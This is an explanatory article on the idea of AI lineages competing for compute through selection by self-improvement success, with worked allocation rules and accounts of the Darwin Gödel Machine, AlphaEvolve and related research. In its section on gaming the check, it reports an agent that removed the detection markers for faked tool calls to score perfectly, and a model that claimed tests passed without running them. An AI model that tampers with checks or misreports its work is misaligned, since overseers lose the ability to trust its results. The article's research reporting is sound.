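# Competition for compute as a selection pressure among AI models, and its risks

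## What does it mean for AI models to compete for compute?

Competition for compute is a proposed way of developing artificial intelligence in which many AI models share a limited pool of computing power. The models that are best at improving themselves, or at building better successors, would get more of it, while models that failed to improve would lose their share and leave no successors. The proposal treats AI development as a form of evolution in which models compete for processor time as animals compete for food or territory.

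This version of the idea comes from a reader's comment on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The reader was responding to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an article by the philosopher Toby Ord on how fast progress could become once AI systems do AI research. Ord describes a sequence in which each system creates the next. The reader proposed a population instead, with models that split into separate lines, diversify and recombine. The pressure on them "might come from competition for compute time". Smarter models that made better improvements would survive and run more experiments, while weaker ones would "die out" because they made poor use of the chips. The reader also claimed that a diverse population would progress further than a single line of models. The comment is a few sentences long and contains no rule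 for dividing the compute.

"Compete" has its ecological sense here, which does not require intent. Two trees compete for light because the light that falls on one does not reach the other.

### Models, successors and lineages

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Many current models work as agents, meaning that software around the model lets it run programs, read files and work on a task for hours. Changing that software or the standing instructions in the model's prompt can affect how well the model performs as much as changing the weights.

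A successor is a model that descends from an earlier one by copying, modification or design, and a lineage is a model together with all its successors. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 account of its own work, reports that Claude now writes most of the code that goes into the company's codebase, so the Claude models form a lineage in this broad sense. Ord uses the term "self-improvement" similarly broadly, to cover an AI system that improves its own files, one that builds an entirely new system, and cases where people still do nearly all of the work.

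Compute means processor time on AI chips. Developers spend it on training models, on running them and on experiments, such as training a small model with an altered recipe to see whether the alteration helps. Ord, drawing on earlier economic models, writes the amount of AI labour available for research as

L = C × A

where C is the compute devoted to the research and A is the computational efficiency of the AI. The formula makes plain what the competition would be about. If C is fixed for everyone together, a lineage can do more research only by becoming more efficient or by taking compute that another lineage would have used.

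### Why compute stays scarce

The supply of chips is growing quickly. In October 2026, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023, when ChatGPT's success set off a rush for Nvidia's new H100 chip, quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold.

Demand from the leading developers has grown even faster. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grows about fourfold a year, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. It also reports that the hourly price of renting a GPU, the type of chip that does most AI work, rose by about 30% in early 2026. A price increase while supply is growing this quickly is fairly direct evidence of a shortage.

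A rich laboratory can currently grow by outbidding users other than its largest rivals, since the five developers with the most compute together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That could change if the largest developers keep growing faster than everyone else. Epoch AI calculates that if two laboratories together start with a fifth of the total and grow a third faster than the world does, they will hold about 80% of it within five years. One large developer's gains would then come much more directly out of another's share.

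Inside a laboratory, compute is scarce for a different reason. Experiments share the chips with paying customers and with the training of the next large model, and AI agents have reduced everything experiments require except compute. Anthropic reports that running code and producing a result now takes almost no human time, and that its employees, working with capable models, come up with far more ideas than the company has the capacity to pursue. At OpenAI, researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, was doubling roughly every month by October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. No chip supply can keep up with that growth for long, so someone has to decide which experiments run.

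### The conditions for natural selection

Evolution by natural selection can occur outside biology. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin argued in 1970 that it occurs wherever three conditions hold: individuals vary, offspring inherit some of the variation, and individuals with different traits leave different numbers of offspring. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) argues that AI systems also meet these conditions.

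Variation is the easiest to find. Two models can differ in their weights, prompts or surrounding code, and developers constantly produce new variants by training models further or editing a few lines of instructions.

Models can inherit traits in several ways, some more faithful than others. Copying a model's weights reproduces it exactly. Distillation, training a new model on an older model's outputs, passes on much of the behaviour but none of the weights. When a model designs its successor, by writing the training code or choosing the data, the two may have no weights in common, and the successor resembles its parent only to the extent that the parent's choices produce a resemblance. This last route matters most to the reader's proposal but is also the least certain, because a model that is good at designing models may well design one that is good at something else.

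In this setting, unequal reproduction means that some models get more compute than others. A model without processor time can't run or train anything. Extinction is less final for a model than for a species, because its weights may still be stored and someone could revive it later. Until then, its lineage stops developing.

A model's fitness can therefore be measured by the compute its descendants receive, whatever the reason. Suppose one model leaves three successors that run for a total of 600 GPU-hours, and another leaves one successor that runs for 100. The first model is six times as fit as the second, whether its successors received their compute because they did better research, because staff happened to like the style of their reports, or because the scheduling software had a fault. A selection pressure is any systematic link between a heritable trait and fitness, so any of these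 causes can produce one.

Compute already moves between lineages for reasons other than skill at self-improvement. Epoch AI reports that by May 2026 Anthropic had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre owned by its rival xAI with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100 chips, and part of a second site, for up to $15 billion a year. Anthropic's annualised revenue had just risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in a single quarter. Claude gained the use of processors that xAI had assembled for its own models because Claude sold well. xAI's lineage survived, and the company was expanding its second site at the same time. This is a loose, commercial form of selection, far from the reader's scheme, which would allocate compute by measured improvement alone.

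### Selection between models, and training within one

Gradient descent is the main process that shapes models today, and it is easy to confuse with selection because both improve models by repetition. In gradient descent, a program gives the model an example, measures the error in its output, calculates which way to move each weight to reduce that error, and moves them all slightly. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The process adjusts a single model, with no competing models and no offspring.

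Selection can change a population without changing any individual in it, because some individuals leave more descendants than others. *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) makes a similar distinction in biology between evolution, which changes inherited structure across generations, and learning, which changes the behaviour of one organism. Its experiments put small neural networks into a shared artificial ecology and vary how much each process contributes. Each network has two groups of layers. In one arrangement, crossover and mutation alter both groups. In another, one group evolves while the other learns by reinforcement during the network's lifetime. In a third, both groups learn, and the networks still undergo reproduction and selection.

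Competition for compute would look most like the third arrangement. Gradient descent would produce each model, and the division of compute would determine which trained models became the parents of later ones. A copied model keeps what it learned in training because that learning is stored in its weights, whereas organisms generally do not pass on what they have learned.

### Breeders and ecosystems

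Lewontin's conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* notes that Darwin based his idea of natural selection on the practice of breeders, who choose which animals and plants reproduce. *Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 paper by the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the robotics and AI specialist Steels, uses the same contrast between breeding and natural selection to classify the ways AI could evolve. In a breeder scenario, people set the selection criteria and decide which systems reproduce. In an ecosystem scenario, systems copy themselves and compete in an open environment where nobody decides which survive.

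Computer scientists have long worked with small versions of both artificial and natural selection. *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (2021) classes evolutionary algorithms as artificial selection and self-replicating programs as natural selection. An evolutionary algorithm creates a population of candidate solutions, scores each one against a stated objective and picks parents by score. A central program runs the process in synchronised generations and keeps the population at a constant size. No central program controls self-replicating programs. Each copies itself on its own schedule, and the population rises and falls with births and deaths and sometimes goes extinct.

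The reader's proposal begins as a breeder scenario, in which people own the chips, choose what counts as an improvement, and can stop a model by cutting off its compute. The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that evolution does not by itself make AI systems selfish or dangerous, and that whether they become so depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) acknowledges that both sides see uncontrolled evolution as a serious threat. They disagree about how close it is and how far human control can be relied on.

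A development programme could also drift from one scenario towards the other without anyone announcing it. For example, a laboratory's staff might control the data centre while models write the tests, judge the results and recommend how to divide compute next. The laboratory would formally have a human breeder, but it is harder to say how much of the selecting that person would still do. That depends on how much of AI development people have already handed over. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between the two scenarios useful but doubt that regulators can apply it until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

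### How much of AI development AI already does

Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but the company warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

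Claude has also become very good at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

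A more open-ended trial tested whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A group of Claude agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared findings with one another. They closed 97% of the gap in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000 in compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

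People are still better than models at choosing what to work on. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unproductive course and asked several models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the human's in 64% of cases. That figure overstates how the model compares with researchers in general, because Anthropic had picked moments when the human chose badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions were rated higher only about 20% of the time.

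In an interview published on 29 November 2026, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article describes AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug the next generation. That counts as self-improvement in Ord's inclusive sense, but the scientists are still part of the process.

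Human involvement makes it hard to compare models that are competing for compute. If an engineer steers most of the changes, the score for the resulting improvement partly measures the engineer's contribution, and compute awarded on that basis may go to the model that worked with better engineers. Anthropic's speed-up test avoids most of this problem because every model gets the same kind of task and works on it alone, but the test covers only a narrow part of building a successor.

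## How would compute be handed out by success at self-improvement?

The reader who proposed the competition gave no rule for dividing the compute, so a laboratory that ran it would have to choose one. Roughly, each lineage would start a round with a share of the chips. It would use that share to propose changes to its code, its prompts or the training of a successor, and to run the experiments that turn those proposals into working systems. The laboratory would then test the results and apply an allocation rule, which converts the measured results into each lineage's share for the next round.

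*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models the same loop. A program's workings determine which successors it proposes, and people determine its fitness by deciding how much compute its descendants receive. The model allows any method of setting that amount.

### Three allocation rules

Take three lineages, A, B and C, with a third of the chips each. After every round the laboratory converts each lineage's test result into a growth factor, the number by which it multiplies the lineage's claim on the chips. A gets 1.2 every time, B gets 1.0 and C gets 0.8. Under a proportional rule,

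new share = old share × growth factor ÷ average growth factor

The average is weighted by each lineage's current share, which keeps the total at 100%. Harris uses the same formula for the effect of selection on a population. In the first round the average is 1.0, so A goes from 33% to 40%. Over ten rounds A's factor compounds to 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, while B's stays at 1 and C's falls to about 0.11. Dividing each factor by the sum of all three gives A about 85% of the chips, B 14% and C 1.5%.

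Most of the change in shares comes from compounding. If the laboratory based shares on the latest scores alone, A would have 40% after both the first round and the tenth. Avida, an artificial-life system from the 1990s, used a proportional rule to share processor time among small self-copying programs.

Under a harsher rule, the laboratory drops the worst half of the lineages after each round and divides their chips among the rest. With three lineages, it can drop only one at a time. It drops C after the first round and B after the second, leaving A with all the chips.

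| After round | Proportional rule (A / B / C) | Dropping the worst (A / B / C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% / 33% / 33% | 33% / 33% / 33% |
| 1 | 40% / 33% / 27% | 50% / 50% / 0% |
| 2 | 47% / 32% / 21% | 100% / 0% / 0% |
| 5 | 65% / 26% / 9% | 100% / 0% / 0% |
| 10 | 85% / 14% / 1.5% | 100% / 0% / 0% |

If the test is accurate, dropping the worst wastes much less compute. A accounts for about 88% of the compute used over the ten rounds, compared with about 60% under the proportional rule.

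Another option is to keep every working variant in an archive, including the weak ones, and to pick parents from it at random, with better odds for better scores. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) does this with a population of coding agents. A simple version gives each variant a weight equal to its growth factor divided by one plus the number of children it already has. At the start, A has a 40% chance of being picked. If A is picked and its child is equally good, A's weight falls to 0.6 and the child enters with 1.2, so A's lineage now has a 50% chance of supplying the next parent. C still has a 22% chance. That chance will shrink as the archive fills up, but it never reaches zero, and one good descendant could raise the lineage's share again.

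C's share never reaches zero under the proportional rule either, but 1.5% of a 1,000-chip cluster is 15 chips, which may be too few to run the experiment that would have let C recover.

The example keeps the growth factors constant, which is unrealistic. A lineage with 85% of the chips can run far more experiments than one with 1.5%, and will probably find more improvements for that reason alone. Unless the laboratory corrects for the compute each lineage used, it will mistake an early lead for skill and give the leader still more chips.

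### What a noisy test does

Suppose the test is unbiased but imprecise, and its errors in each growth factor follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, which is as large as the real gap between A and B. Dropping the worst would then eliminate A, the best lineage, within two rounds in about 24% of cases, and A couldn't come back. Under the proportional rule, A would fail to hold the largest share after ten rounds only about 1% of the time, because errors from different rounds partly cancel out. However, the laboratory would have to run ten rounds of tests and keep giving compute to B and C in the meantime.

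Averaging doesn't remove an error that recurs every round, and the rule would compound that error just as it compounds skill. If the test overrated B by 0.3 each round, B's apparent factor would be 1.3, and it would have about 69% of the chips after ten rounds.

An archive copes well when bad luck lowers a variant's score, because the variant stays available. Good luck is more of a problem, because a variant with an inflated score is drawn extra times until its growing number of children lowers its weight. If the laboratory simply picks the highest of a hundred scores at the end, that score will probably have been inflated by luck, so the finalists need a fresh test.

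The noise can be large in practice. In *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs*, Xing, He and colleagues (2026) had language models improve programs for geometry problems, and ran each set-up ten times with the same model, instructions and budget of 512 model calls. Nearly every run reached a high score on one problem, but on two others, several runs got stuck early at a poor solution and never improved. A laboratory that saw only one run from each of two lineages could easily mistake such luck for a difference in ability.

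### What should the score reward?

A model's performance on a set of tasks is the easiest thing to measure. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses this measure, on the assumption that an agent that is better at coding is also better at rewriting its own code. The assumption is reasonable for coding agents, because rewriting one's own code is a coding task. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, point out that it fails in other domains, since an agent that gets better at writing poetry doesn't necessarily get better at modifying itself.

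The laboratory could instead reward a model for the score of the successor it builds, which is much closer to the reader's proposal. The hyperagents team measures this with improvement@k. The designing agent stays fixed while it produces up to k new agents from a given starting agent and its descendants, and improvement@k is how much better the best of them does on a test than the starting agent. With k set at 50, one measurement takes 50 rounds of building and testing, while a task score takes a single test.

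Some of a model's influence also appears only in later generations. When the same team chose which agents to carry over to a new domain, it credited each agent with its descendants' gains, discounted by the number of generations in between, because the original agent contributes less to a distant improvement. If the discount were one half per generation, a grandchild's ten-point gain would count as much as a child's five-point gain. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which also evaluates an agent by the whole branch that descends from it.

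Handing out compute by rate of improvement can favor weak programs, because a small gain on a low score is a large percentage. *AdaEvolve* (2026) describes a system that divides a population of programs into separate groups, called islands, and sends compute to the islands most likely to improve. If one island goes from 80 points to 88 and another from 2 to 4, the first has improved by 10% and the second by 100%. A rule based on percentage gains would give far more compute to the second island, whose programs are nearly useless. AdaEvolve avoids this by dividing every island's gain by the best score on any island. With 80 as the divisor, the gains are 10% and 2.5%.

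All of these rewards depend on a test with a definite result. Harris also considers having people decide who gets compute, for instance by talking with the models or trying to gauge their alignment. People can assess qualities that no benchmark measures, but models can then gain compute by impressing the judges.

### Shared findings and the cost of testing

Credit is hard to assign once lineages learn from one another. If lineage B adopts a faster training program that lineage A wrote, B's next score partly reflects A's work. Researchers build this borrowing into their systems because it speeds up the search. In *AdaEvolve*, each island, a separately evolving population of programs, periodically sends its best programs to the next island in a ring.

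A laboratory could ban sharing between lineages, which would make the scores easier to interpret but force each lineage to rediscover what others had already found. Or it could allow sharing and try to trace which lineage contributed what, for example by removing a borrowed component and testing again. With ten borrowed components that affect one another, testing every combination would take 2¹⁰, or 1,024, tests.

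Each test also takes compute away from the research it is supposed to guide. If an agent would solve 40% of all possible tasks, a test of 10 tasks measures this rate with a standard error of about 15 percentage points, a test of 60 with about 6, and a test of 200 with about 3.5. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks. If the successor is a new model rather than new software around an old model, someone has to train it before testing can begin.

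The usual remedy is to test in stages, giving every candidate a short test and then giving longer tests to those that do well. This saves a great deal of compute but risks dropping a good candidate because of a bad first result.

### Earlier methods

Machine-learning researchers have used simple versions of these rules for years to decide which training runs to continue. Successive halving starts many runs with different settings, gives each a little compute, then repeatedly stops the worst half and doubles the compute given to each of the rest. Suppose 16 runs get one GPU-hour each, the best eight get two more each, the best four get four more, the best two get eight more and the winner gets 16 more. The winner has then trained for 31 GPU-hours, and all the runs together have used 80. Training all 16 runs for 31 GPU-hours each would have taken 496.

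Successive halving can discard settings that start slowly but finish well. Hyperband, which Lisha Li and colleagues published in 2018, addresses this by repeating the procedure with different numbers of runs and starting budgets. Some repetitions start many runs on tiny budgets, while others start a few runs on budgets large enough for slow starters to improve before the runs are compared.

Population-based training, which Max Jaderberg and colleagues introduced in 2017, comes closer to evolution. It trains a group of models side by side, compares them at intervals, and replaces the weights and settings of weaker models with copies from better ones. It then slightly changes the copied settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, and continues training.

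Both methods move compute from weak lines to strong ones, but neither involves self-improvement, because the competing models don't design anything. A fixed program written by people changes the settings, so a model that would be very good at designing successors gains no advantage from that skill.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine lets the competitors redesign themselves. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change helps. Such proofs are practically impossible for real software, so Zhang and colleagues, at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI, replaced them with tests. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the Darwin Gödel Machine as an ICLR 2026 paper and calls it the first practical Gödel machine built on a pretrained model.

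The experiment started with one simple coding agent, which was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. In each iteration, the system picked a parent from the archive. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, read the record of a task the parent had failed and suggested one general improvement. The parent then wrote that improvement into a copy of its own code. The researchers ran 80 iterations and kept every modified copy that worked and could still edit code.

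The chance of becoming a parent depended on an agent's score α, the fraction of test tasks it solved, and on n, its number of working children:

weight = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 ÷ (1 + n)

Each agent's chance of becoming a parent was its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The first factor in the weight strongly favours high scores. If neither has children, an agent that solves 50% of the tasks is about ten times as likely to be chosen as one that solves 20%. The second factor favours agents with fewer children, so once the stronger agent has nine or ten and the weaker one still has none, the stronger agent is no more likely to be chosen.

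On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems from open-source projects, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The agents had found ways to view and replace parts of a file instead of the whole file, and to try a problem several times and choose among the attempts. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their parents, so a strict rule of dropping the worst agents might have ended that line.

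Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed. The Polyglot scores here are for the smaller set of tasks used during the search.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

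This is some of the best direct evidence on allocation rules for self-modifying agents. Sampling from an archive of all variants beat always choosing the current best by 8 to 10 percentage points. Letting improved agents make the next changes also beat having the original agent make every change, so some of the gain came from agents getting better at improving themselves.

The comparison has weaknesses, though. The team ran the full system three times on Polyglot, with a mean of 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but reported only one run on SWE-bench. That run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, while the version without an archive and the one with a fixed designer cost about $10,000 each. With equal budgets, the gap might have been smaller.

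Much of the money went on testing. Every new agent attempted 10 tasks, those that passed attempted 50 more, and the leading agents attempted 200 in total. Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. About half of the 80 new agents could still edit code, so testing all of those on 60 tasks would cost roughly $14,000, or nearly two thirds of the total cost.

The improvements carried over to a newer model on SWE-bench but hardly at all on Polyglot. When the researchers switched to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, with the same newer model, the evolved agent solved 36.8% and the original 35.6%. Some of the changes evolved on Polyglot apparently compensated for weaknesses of the particular model used in the search.

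The largest difference from the reader's proposal is that the agents rewrote their tools and working methods but never changed the weights of the model itself, Claude. The researchers left retraining to future work because of its cost. All the agents descended from one ancestor and used the same models to modify themselves, so the competition was between variants within one lineage. The reward was also smaller than a share of the chips, since a successful agent got more chances to produce children but no more compute for each attempt.

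### How an agent gamed its check

Zhang and colleagues also tried the system on a different problem, which was that Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out an imaginary use of a tool as plain text when its input became very long. In one case it reported that six software tests had passed, though it had run nothing.

To detect this, the researchers had the agent's software add markers to the record whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers turned up in the model's own text, the model must have been imitating a tool call. They scored every agent from 0 to 2 on three tasks, hid the checking code, and told the agents not to change the markers.

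After 150 iterations, agent 96 had legitimately scored 1.67 by reducing the number of false tool calls. Agent 114 had a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage, but it had removed the markers that the check used to find false tool calls in the record. The model could still make such calls undetected.

A proportional rule would have given agent 114 about a fifth more compute than agent 96. More rounds of testing wouldn't have corrected this, because the error would have recurred each time. The researchers noticed it because they read the code. They also report that hiding the checking functions made such gaming less frequent but didn't eliminate it.

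### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) evolves programs to solve problems, some of which concern Google's own computing. A person supplies a starting program and code that automatically scores each new version. The system takes a parent program from a database, along with other earlier programs as inspiration, and gives them to Google's Gemini models, which propose edits. An evaluator runs the edited program, and the result goes into the database.

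Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, AlphaEvolve keeps a varied collection of past attempts and tests new candidates in stages. Its compute budgets can be much larger, and it can feasibly use about 100 compute-hours to test a single candidate. Performance was clearly worse in an experiment that gave Gemini the same initial program every time instead of letting it build on earlier results.

One evolved program helps decide which machine in Google's data centres should run each job. A poor choice can leave a machine with free processors but no free memory, so it can't take more work. The program recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide, and Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that it had been in use for over a year by May 2025. In Ord's formula for AI research labour, L = C × A, the recovered resources add to C, the compute available.

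AlphaEvolve also sped up an important operation in Gemini's training by 23%. That reduced total training time by 1%, which implies that the operation had taken up about a twentieth of it. This is self-improvement in Ord's broad sense, since Gemini helped speed up Gemini's training. But Novikov and colleagues describe the gains as moderate and say it takes months for them to feed back into the next version of AlphaEvolve.

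A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system was regularly used in designing the company's next AI chips. It also reported that the system had taken two days to find a better way to manage temporary storage, while earlier work of that kind had taken people months. Outside customers use it too. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. The system was released generally in July 2026, according to Nawalgaria, a product manager at Google.

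AlphaEvolve shows that such a search can free a meaningful amount of compute, but the system doesn't compete for that compute. The 0.7% it recovered can be used for any purpose in Google's data centres, and no version of Gemini gets a larger share for having found the saving. The models don't change during a search, and people choose the problems. The system also needs an automatic score, which is easy to write for a program's running time but very hard for the quality of a research plan.

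### Successors in 2026

Two of the same researchers worked with colleagues at Meta and elsewhere to develop hyperagents, which extend the Darwin Gödel Machine beyond coding. In the original system, people wrote the procedure for choosing what an agent should improve, and the agents couldn't change it. A hyperagent contains both the part that does the task and the part that designs new versions, and it can rewrite either.

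The researchers tested it on predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, and on writing reward functions, the scoring rules that train simulated robots. The median test score for paper review rose from 0 to 0.71, though part of that gain was trivial because the starting agent scored 0 only for failing to use the required answer format. On the robot task, the score rose from 0.06 to 0.37. The original Darwin Gödel Machine did much worse at both. A version of it that people had adapted by hand to the new tasks scored 0.59 and 0.35, not significantly different from the hyperagents' results.

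Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the agents had become better designers. They took hyperagents evolved on papers and robots and had them build agents for a new task, grading answers to mathematical olympiad problems. The original designer's median improvement was zero in 50 attempts, while the evolved hyperagents made large gains. In a further comparison, nearly all of the benefit came from the designing part of the agent. Skill at building successors can therefore be inherited and carried over to new work, at least on this small scale, as the reader's proposal requires.

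Work on the allocation rule itself has produced more mixed results. Xing and colleagues treated dividing compute as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must choose among slot machines with unknown odds. Their program kept ten searches going and gave each new model call to a search that was doing well or had few results so far. Across eight combinations of model and problem, its average scores were 12.3% higher than those of the strongest of three established evolutionary methods, using the same model, instructions and test.

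Some of that gain came from running ten searches instead of one. One problem was to place 11 points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible. On a scale where 1.0 matches the best published solution, a single search with one model averaged 0.68. Ten searches that took turns reached 0.72, and the best bandit rule reached 0.87, though with a standard error of 0.17. On another problem with a different model, taking turns scored 0.95 and the same bandit rule scored 0.86. Spreading the budget over 50 searches could also leave each with too little compute to make progress. The paper concludes that allocation "amplifies an existing signal but cannot create one".

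In these experiments the language model stayed the same, and lines of solutions to a problem competed. The hyperagents' underlying models didn't change either, and in the main experiments people fixed the rule for choosing parents. The system could alter that rule only in preliminary trials. The original Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed rule to save money, and its paper warned that evolving the rule too could take exponentially more compute for the same improvement.

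## Would the competition produce better self-improvers?

Giving more compute to the better lineages raises the average quality of the population if successors resemble their parents. Models that redesign their successors can break that condition by making them better or worse than their parents. The population geneticist George Price derived an equation that separates the effect of selection from the effect of redesign.

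### The Price equation

The equation gives the change in the average value of any measurable trait over one generation. In words:

change in the average = effect of selection + effect of redesign

In symbols:

z̄(t+1) − z̄(t) = Cov(f ÷ ⟨f⟩, z) + Σ wₙ (z′ₙ − zₙ)

Here z is the value of the trait in a model and z̄ is its average across the population. The model's fitness, f, is its growth factor under the allocation rule, and ⟨f⟩ is the average growth factor. The covariance is positive when models with more of the trait also tend to get more compute. In the last term, z′ₙ is the average value of the trait among the successors of model n, and wₙ is the share of compute that model n holds after selection.

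Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, from 1930, covers the special case in which the trait is fitness itself and every successor is an exact copy of its parent. The last term is then zero, and the covariance becomes a variance:

⟨f(t+1)⟩ − ⟨f(t)⟩ = Var(f) ÷ ⟨f⟩

A variance can't be negative, so average fitness never falls. In the earlier example, lineages A, B and C have equal shares and growth factors of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8. Their average is 1 and their variance is (0.2² + 0² + 0.2²) ÷ 3, or about 0.027, so by the theorem the new average should be 1.027. The first-round shares under the proportional rule give the same result, since 0.40 × 1.2 + 0.33 × 1.0 + 0.27 × 0.8 is about 1.027.

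Without redesign, selection only moves compute between existing lineages, so the average growth factor cannot exceed 1.2, the highest present at the start.

If every model designs successors with a growth factor 0.05 below its own, selection still adds 0.027, but redesign subtracts 0.05, and the average falls to 0.977. If the successors' growth factors are instead 0.1 above their parents', the average rises to 1.127, and nearly four fifths of the gain comes from redesign. The laboratory sets the effect of selection through its allocation rule, but the effect of redesign depends on what the models design. The reader's proposal works only if redesign raises the average or selection is strong enough to outweigh the loss.

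### Why Fisher's guarantee fails

Most mutations in DNA are small, and those that affect fitness usually reduce it. Selection pushes average fitness up, mutation pushes it down, and a population can settle where the two balance. Even then, the fittest type doesn't necessarily win. Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, illustrates this with a model known as "survival of the flattest", in which a population clusters around a peak in fitness and mutations scatter its offspring:

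long-run growth = peak fitness × (2 ÷ (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν)))^(d/2)

The number ν is the variance of the mutations divided by the square of the peak's width, and d is the number of dimensions in which organisms can vary. With two dimensions, a narrow peak with a fitness of 2 and ν = 1 gives long-run growth of 0.76, because most offspring land off the peak. A broad peak with a fitness of 1.5 and ν = 0.01 gives 1.36. Experiments on evolving viruses have confirmed the prediction.

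The AI counterpart would be an agent that performs very well but breaks whenever anyone edits its code. An ordinary agent that is easy to modify could outlast it. The formula doesn't apply to such agents, because it assumes that a mutation is equally likely in either direction. An AI that designs its successor makes large, directed changes, so parent and offspring may have little in common after a single generation.

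### Harris's tree of programs

Harris's model, from April 2026, replaces random mutation with an infinite tree. The root is the first program, and the branches lead to its possible successors, their successors and so on. No path returns to an earlier program. This is a reasonable simplification because there are so many possible programs. About 7 × 10^2,408,239,965,311 different programs could each fit into one terabyte, though nearly all would crash or run forever.

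The design kernel, Q, gives the probability that a program proposes each possible successor, and people don't control it. They control only fitness, f. If program m has y units of compute, its successor n gets

Q(n from m) × f(m) × y

For example, a program with 10 units and a fitness of 1.2 has 12 units to pass on. If it proposes one successor 70% of the time and another 30%, the first gets 8.4 units and the second gets 3.6. As under the proportional rule, the units are claims on compute that a laboratory would scale to fit the chips it has.

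People can refuse to run a successor, but they can choose only from those that programs propose. The first program therefore determines which parts of the tree the process can ever reach.

### Lineage exponents

A program's own fitness covers one generation. To measure its long-run success, Harris starts with one unit of compute at the program and adds up what all its descendants hold after s generations. If that total is Z(s), then

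lineage exponent = limit of Z(s)^(1/s) as s grows

This exponent is the long-run average growth factor per generation. It's a geometric average, because growth compounds from one generation to the next, so bad generations lower it more than they would lower an ordinary average. A lineage that alternates between factors of 1.6 and 0.6 has an ordinary average of 1.1, but it shrinks by 4% every two generations, because 1.6 × 0.6 is 0.96. Its exponent is about 0.98, so a lineage that holds steady at 1.0 will outcompete it.

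A lineage can also have a high present score but a low exponent. Suppose lineages P and Q each start with one unit. P grows by a factor of 1.5 in the first round and 1.1 in every later round, while Q does not grow in the first round and then grows by a factor of 1.3 in every later round.

| After round | P | Q | Q's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 40% |
| 2 | 1.65 | 1.30 | 44% |
| 3 | 1.82 | 1.69 | 48% |
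| 4 | 2.00 | 2.20 | 52% |
| 10 | 3.54 | 10.60 | 75% |
| 20 | 9.17 | 146.19 | 94% |

Q overtakes P in the fourth round because its exponent is higher (1.3 versus 1.1), and P's strong first round makes no difference in the long run. A rule that drops the weaker lineage after round one would eliminate Q, even with a perfectly accurate test. The proportional rule leaves Q with 40% of the compute, which is enough for it to recover.

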